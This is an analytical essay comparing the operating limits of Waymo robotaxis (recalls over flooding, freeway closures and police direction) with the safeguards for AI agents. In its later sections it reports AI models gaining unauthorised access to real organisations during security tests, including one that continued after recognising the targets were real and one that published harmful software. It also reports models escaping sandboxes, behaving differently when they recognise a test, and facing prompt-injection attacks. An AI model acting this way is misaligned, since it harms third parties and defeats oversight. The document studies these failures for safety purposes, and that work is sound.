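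The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight. Applicants should define an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component and show that their data represent it. The system should also be able to check during use that both the range and the distribution of its inputs stay within the ODD. A component trained on a set of images of which 1% were foggy could therefore be outside its approved conditions on a day when half the images are foggy, even if the fog is no denser than in the training images.

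The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles in June, but they are not yet in force. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under a formal notice issued on 30 July, however, the text is still a draft, Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027. The United States isn't a party to that agreement, so the regulation wouldn't bind a Waymo car in Phoenix even after adoption.

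According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft relies mainly on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring in service, and less on strict pass/fail tests. This suits rare conditions, because no short list of tests could cover them. It also makes the manufacturer's own description of the operational design domain (ODD) more important, but the first version lacks a standard way to describe an ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, NHTSA suggested further work on topics including driving in work zones (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

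### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The current swept it into Salado Creek, the Miami Herald reports. Nobody was hurt.

According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected potentially untraversable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". A better water detector might therefore not have saved it. Slowing down helps in fog because it shortens the stopping distance, but it does not keep deep water from carrying a car away.

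The word "potentially" matters because the car had to decide without knowing whether the water was too deep. Suppose driving into deep water does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. The car should then stop whenever the probability that the water is too deep exceeds 1%. On a fast road, a needless stop is more dangerous because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. If deep water does only ten times as much harm as a needless stop there, the threshold rises to 10%. The defect concerned higher-speed roads, where the cars might slow but not stop, so such a trade-off may have contributed, although the filing doesn't give the cause.

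Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. No car had to visit a workshop, since Waymo owns the fleet and applied the first remedy the same day. That remedy narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by adding weather-related controls and changing the maps, so cars would avoid fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe it in an amended report.

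The weather limits failed in Atlanta about a month later. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory. Waymo also monitors other signals, but evidently those didn't keep the cars away either. One of the newspaper's reporters was in a Waymo taxi that first got stuck when it drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety.

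Waymo didn't answer a newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main. A limit on driving in bad weather wouldn't cover that case, because a main can burst on a clear day. The car would be safe only if it recognised the water and responded correctly.

Waymo suspended its robotaxi service in five cities because of flood risk. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith called a pause the right short-term decision, but argued that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather because the rest of the world has to. Suspending service whenever it rains hard also leaves passengers to find other transport during the storm.

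### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeways to its riders in November 2025. Five months later, its cars began entering construction zones, the company reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
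| 19–21 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving, then suspends all freeway rides in the US |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
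| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The incidents in April and May were different problems. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closures. These were planned, so Waymo could also reduce the risk by improving its advance information about them. In the Bay Area, according to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car with the wrong priorities can drive through the cones even if it has detected all of them. Like the planner behind the delivery van, its planner can choose a seriously flawed plan because every alternative scores worse.

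The June update addressed both problems. It improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also gave remote agents more ways to help a car that has entered one, and added a degraded mode in which a car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The lower speed does reduce the danger here, since it gives workers and the car more time to react, but the mode won't start if the car fails to detect the zone.

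After the return to freeways, the three cars near Burlingame again entered a closure. The next day's incident involved a traffic break, in which police vehicles weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. Officers use it to clear debris or slow drivers approaching an accident. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering one but staying behind the police car. A traffic break involves no cones and isn't on a map. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) notes that an ODD doesn't define how traffic behaves, so an ODD description might not mention traffic breaks either.

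Waymo says the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The California DMV nevertheless found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

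One of Waymo's 19 November recalls again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source that cites the filing, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, three more on 9 November, and a fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

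The June update may still have prevented many incursions. Waymo had meanwhile enlarged its fleet and added freeways in Austin, so to compare the two periods, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars encountered in each and how many they handled correctly.

### When the boundary disappears from view

The other November recall began with a collision on 8 May 2026, at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, the Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

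In this case the car complied with the limit until it could no longer detect the officer who had imposed it. A latch, like the one in some safety controllers, would keep the instruction in force until the officer withdrew it. But officers sometimes leave without waving each car on, so the car also needs a rule for when an old instruction expires. The instruction must last long enough to keep the car out of crossing traffic, but not so long that the car blocks the junction.

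Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November. The update can help with hidden officers, but Hogan lists harder cases, such as a detour onto a freeway the car isn't allowed to use. The car must then either disobey the officer or leave its geofence. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) similarly suggests that a driverless lorry may have to enter a minimal risk condition if a detour leads outside its ODD. A lorry that stops on a narrow detour route could block everyone else.

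### Why a patch does not bound the next failure

Updates can also cause failures. In 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its stop arm was still out. A long-standing feature was meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused the problem only after the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes classified a stopped car as blocking the bus, and the car moved on. The old feature and the new predictions may have seemed harmless separately.

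Waymo had installed a fix by 17 November 2025. The Austin school district counted at least five more violations after the company said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

A patch for a known scenario can be worthwhile and still leave most of the unknown ones untouched. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the size of this remainder in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If N is the number of situations observed so far and N₁ is the number of types observed exactly once, then

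probability that the next situation is of a new type ≈ N₁/N

Suppose a fleet has met 1,000 freeway closures, and engineers have sorted them into types by layout, signs and lighting. If 30 types occurred only once, about 3% of future closures will be of a type nobody has recorded. Fixing every fault in the recorded types doesn't change that 3%. At 500 closures a week, the fleet would meet about 15 closures of unrecorded types the next week.

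The cars may handle most of these closures correctly, so 3% is not a failure rate. The estimate also assumes that future closures come from the same distribution as past ones, so a company that expands to another city or begins to drive at night can expect more new types than the formula predicts. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort closures into types. If they treat all closures with cones as one type, they will find few new types and may miss differences that matter.

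### California's coarser limit

A car can comply with California's freeway ban without recognising a construction zone, because freeways are on its map and it can check its position long before it reaches a ramp. The ban therefore protects freeway workers even if the cars get no better at recognising cones. But it is much broader than the problem, because most freeway miles have no closures.

Narrow limits often allow more useful driving than broad ones but are harder to follow. A rule to stay out of closed lanes forbids little that is useful, but closures can change overnight, and the car has to detect them with the same perception system that may be at fault. A freeway ban is easier to follow because freeway locations hardly ever change, but it rules out more useful trips. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman welcomed the ban as a firmer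 response than regulators had given before, and pointed out that it makes airport trips much less attractive. Those trips may now take city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so some of the risk may move there.

California's April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's autonomous cars drive, and how many it runs. When emergency officials close an area electronically, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message. Officials can therefore set a geofence during a crisis, though a car stuck in traffic may be unable to leave.

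Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington (2026). The notices record violations that don't cause a crash, but only those an officer sees.

To get a commercial permit, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and submit a safety case. This testing can reveal everyday faults, but a dangerous situation that occurs once in a million miles has only about a 5% chance of occurring during 50,000 miles of testing.

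### Can the average record still be good?

By its own figures, Waymo has 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A 2024 study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The study is only partly independent because Waymo staff helped write it, but a company has less control over insurance claims than over how it classifies its own crashes.

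The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analyses federal data and finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the company added cars. For example, if a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate falls by a quarter, it has three times as many crashes.

Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November. That share isn't adjusted for miles driven, so it mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet.

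The safety record and the freeway failures are compatible too. In a made-up example, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 0.7, which is 82.5% fewer. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure, where robotaxis have 50 injury crashes per million miles, five times the human rate of 10. The robotaxis' overall rate rises only from 0.7 to about 0.705, so they still have about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

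In this example, replacing human drivers with robotaxis would prevent many injuries but put road workers in greater danger than before. The average injury rate doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, particularly for the workers.

Crash rates don't count incursions that end without a collision. If the count of 11 autumn incidents is right, and each had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, that chance could be as high as 24% and there would still be no collisions one time in 20. But the incidents weren't independent, because cars with the same software made the same mistake on the same day. Seven human drivers would be less likely to misread one type of closure in the same way.

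Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in the WPXI report that driverless cars remain safer than human drivers, according to the data, but often fail to understand context. Waymo's long record also provides little evidence about freeway driving, since riders have been able to take freeway trips only since late 2025, with two interruptions.

### What would justify a return to the freeway?

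California will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures in a row without entering any wrongly. The closures would have to be representative, because 3,000 passes by the same row of cones could leave other layouts untested. Strictly, any relevant software update would restart the count. Simulation can supply more cases, but mainly of the types engineers have thought to include.

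The DMV could also reopen freeways in part, for example only on sections and at hours with no scheduled roadworks. A car could check its route against a list of roadworks before setting off. This limit would have helped in Phoenix, where the closures were planned, but not on Interstate 280, where the police set up a closure without advance notice.

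## Do these methods carry over to software agents?

A robotaxi's limits concern roads and weather. A software agent's developers also assume certain operating conditions, and these can change overnight. Such an agent is usually a language model connected to tools that let it do things like search a mailbox or change a file. It reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call.

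### What counts as a shift for an agent

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, describe an agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ), which chooses the next tool call aₜ on the basis of the history

hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the user's request and each o is the result of a call. The requests, the tools or the results can shift separately, or they can all shift together when the agent moves to a new kind of work. Errors spread because every result enters the history. If a calendar tool starts returning times in another time zone, the agent may book a room for the wrong hour and then send invitations with the same mistake.

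Renaming a tool without changing what it does is a covariate shift, since the right action stays the same. If the tool keeps its name and description but does something else, that is a concept shift. When the description reflects the change, the agent has all the information it needs but may not use it. Lv and colleagues tested this with a tool that multiplied a number by 0.5 in training and by 0.1 afterwards, and whose description was updated to match.

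One study trained a small model (7 billion parameters) on 6,050 examples, in one version by imitation and in another by reinforcement learning. Both versions were nearly perfect under unchanged conditions but did worse after shifts. The version trained by imitation tended to rely on familiar tool names, while the one trained by reinforcement learning was poor at recognising tasks that had no solution. Because the model is so small, the results are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often current ones do.

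Changed permissions are harder to notice. If an agent that could only read a database is now allowed to delete records, its inputs may look the same, but a mistaken command does far more damage. Longer tasks have more steps where an error can occur and give the surroundings more time to change. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on a grid puzzle in which hazards can spread and the rules can change during play.

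### Small edits to an agent's surroundings

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested how ten models handle such changes. They took 25 tasks from each of two collections, APEX-Agents (work in banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work with ordinary software). Each task had 12 altered versions, each with something missing, superfluous or wrong in one of four places: the request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Every version could still be solved, though the agent sometimes had to ask for the missing information.

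| Model | APEX-Agents, original → altered | Relative loss | Toolathlon, original → altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

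Of the ten models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but its score dropped the most on the altered ones, so a company that chose by the original score would have picked the most fragile model. The smaller differences between models mean little, because each model attempted each original task only once and a single Toolathlon task is worth four points.

Rewriting a tool description lowered the success rate of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5.3. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a missing tool being easy to notice, whereas a false description causes no error message. However, there were only 19 tasks, so the drops represent four tasks and one task respectively.

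They also read the records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the record contains no remark that anything might be wrong, and none of the 30 contains any suspicion that somebody had changed the inputs. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Some of the failures might be due to chance, since the model might also have failed a second attempt at the original task, but chance doesn't explain the lack of suspicion.

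Developers can add such disturbances to the training data, as Lv and colleagues propose. Robotics engineers use the same idea when they vary friction or lighting at random in simulation. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) adapts it by varying the wording of requests and the list of tools. As with the coin in CoinRun, this helps only if developers vary the feature that later changes.

### A simulation connected to the internet

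On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look.

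The testers also believed the prompt. They ran the models without the monitoring and filters used on the released versions, because they wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. This is safe only in a sealed environment, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the machines had live internet access. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company noticed the open connection until late July.

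Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Sign that the target was real | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Its written reasoning eventually identified the company's systems as real | Continued in all four runs, and in two of them reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise |
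| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Its reasoning noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real | Concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was in 2026, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model, one run | The machine it had entered belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise | Stopped, after it had already broken in |

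The models' inputs need not have looked unusual at first, because testers deliberately make simulations realistic, so a real company and a good imitation can look alike. The consequences of each command had changed, as they do for a car on ice, and the prompt gave the models the wrong information about this.

A model can still act sensibly under such uncertainty. Suppose a prompt of this kind is wrong in one test out of 1,000, and the model sees something 100 times as likely on a live network as in a simulation. The chance that the network is live is then about 9%. If an attack on a real company does 100 times as much harm as a needlessly abandoned test, the model should stop whenever that chance is above 1%, as with the flooded road. But a model that follows this rule will also abandon many realistic simulations, so its testers will learn less about what it can do. Anthropic suggests the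 simpler remedy of stating in the prompt which systems the model may touch.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (whether they pursue what people intend). That explains how the models reached real systems, but it is a less convincing account of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising in its reasoning that the systems were real. Anthropic also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the newest model's better behaviour, because the three incidents were uncontrolled and involved different scenarios. At the time of the disclosure, it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation.

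Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Days earlier, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that case there was a boundary, but the models got past it using a previously unknown software flaw.

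The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of a single security challenge, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. That is about 8% of runs, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Anthropic averaged over many tests and AISI reported on the one that went wrong. Anthropic's rate would be a poor guide to any particular test in which a model gets stuck and finds a way out, as happened in two of its three incidents.

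### When the model recognises the test

Tests predict real behaviour less well if a model can recognise them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of 746 records of tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that can recognise tests need not act on that ability, but some apparently do. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test. The effect can also go the other way. According to Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini sometimes takes more undesired actions when its reasoning treats a scenario as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences, which resembles the Mythos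 5 case. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that a model can act on awareness it never puts into words, so reading its reasoning may not reveal the problem. A test therefore measures how often a model fails in situations it may take for tests, and running it more times makes that estimate more precise but no closer to the failure rate in real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

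### Permission limits as a design domain

Permission limits constrain an agent roughly as a restricted ODD constrains a car. An agent can work in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer with a fixed set of files and network connections. The computer enforces these limits, so they don't depend on estimating conditions, as a car's limits can depend on estimating visibility. Somebody still has to check that the boundary exists, which is what went wrong in July.

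Sandboxes are safe but need a lot of maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new ability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The alternative is to ask the user before each action, but users tend to weaken that limit over time. In June 2026, nearly half the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

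Agents also have an advantage over cars because people can undo much of what an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements itself, without seeing what happened outside the call. The figure is also per call, so a task with 200 calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one irreversible call if such calls were spread evenly. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, so some agents hardly ever make one while others make many.

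### Questions instead of takeover requests

An agent that asks for clarification hands a decision back to a person, much as a Level 3 car does with a takeover request. The car allows about ten seconds for a response, but an agent asking which of two designs the user prefers can usually wait until the next morning. The time limit, which is the most difficult part of a handover on the road, is therefore often absent.

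In half a million sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by clarifying vague requests (13%) and getting approval before an action (11%). The most common reason users interrupted was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), so the agent had probably failed to ask in some of those cases.

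New users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were also twice as likely to let the agent run without approving each action. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. It could also mean that more goes wrong when nobody checks actions in advance, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also come from one company's product and can't show whether the agent asked its questions at the right moments. Like a takeover request, a question depends on the agent detecting a problem, and the failing agent in Xu and colleagues' audit hardly ever did.

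Approval prompts have the weakness that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

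People refused only six of the commands that the classifier would have allowed. Using human review and the classifier together would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a real database. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

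Auto mode resembles runtime assurance, but its decision module is a learned model, so it has an error rate rather than a proof of correctness. Strangely, after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it falls back to manual approval, which did far worse in the study. A user who has just seen several blocks may pay more attention than the testers did, but the study didn't measure that.

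### Proofs and safe stops

Reachability analysis carries over poorly. For a braking car, engineers agree on the variables and on the equation that links them. An agent's state includes files, accounts, other programs and the people who read its emails, and there is no agreed model of how a command changes all of these. Without one, we cannot calculate the set R(t; A) or the rate of change of a barrier function h.

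Administrators can prove narrower claims about an agent without considering its reasoning. They list the machines and accounts that its passwords open, add everything reachable from those, and assume that the agent will try everything. If the list contains no customer database, the agent can't delete one, however badly it behaves. The proof holds only if the list is complete and the software has no unknown flaws. The first condition failed in Anthropic's tests because of an open connection nobody knew about, and the second failed when OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw.

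Stopping is usually safer for an agent than for a car, which can block an ambulance if it stops in the road. An agent's half-written report can wait. The exception is an operation that does harm if left half finished. If an agent stops after paying 400 of 1,000 invoices and somebody restarts the job without a record of those payments, it will pay those 400 invoices again. An agent that moves records by deleting each original before checking the copy can lose data if it stops at the wrong moment.

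Databases have long used transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. Emails and bank transfers to strangers have no equivalent, so an agent needs a check before the first step that nobody can undo, which corresponds to the last moment to brake. In one case inside Anthropic, auto mode flagged commands that would have shut down processes on about 2,000 computing units, before any of them ran. Stopping an agent later may achieve little. The software that Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour, and halting the model would not have removed it from the systems that had already installed it.

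### Is an agent enough like a vehicle?

The comparison is strongest where people are involved. Testers who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on behaved like the operators in the old vigilance studies. A user who returns to an agent after an hour has to work out what it has done, just as a driver taking over from an automated car has to work out the traffic. Agent designers would do better to use the results of aviation's forty years of experiments with attention and alerts than to repeat them.

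These methods carry over less well to changes in an agent's surroundings because, unlike ice on a road, attackers look for weaknesses. They can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 such attacks ten times each on Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. That is a good result, but ten attempts at the same attack are not ten independent samples, and with 72 attacks the true success rate for new ones of the same kind could still be about 4%. Attackers will also look for other kinds, so there is no fixed distribution to which an error-rate bound could apply.

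Unlike a car sliding towards a barrier on ice, a software agent that can't reach its target may search for another route. A more capable agent will find more routes, so a limit that held for last year's model may fail for its successor, even when nothing else has changed.

Agents are easier to study than vehicles in other ways. Engineers can record every command, restore the same starting point and run a failed task a thousand times, with little risk of harm if the environment really is sealed. Aviation's main advantage is that it has independent investigators. The NTSB investigated the Roselawn crash independently of the airline and the manufacturer, whereas the public account of the incidents caused by Anthropic's models comes mainly from Anthropic.
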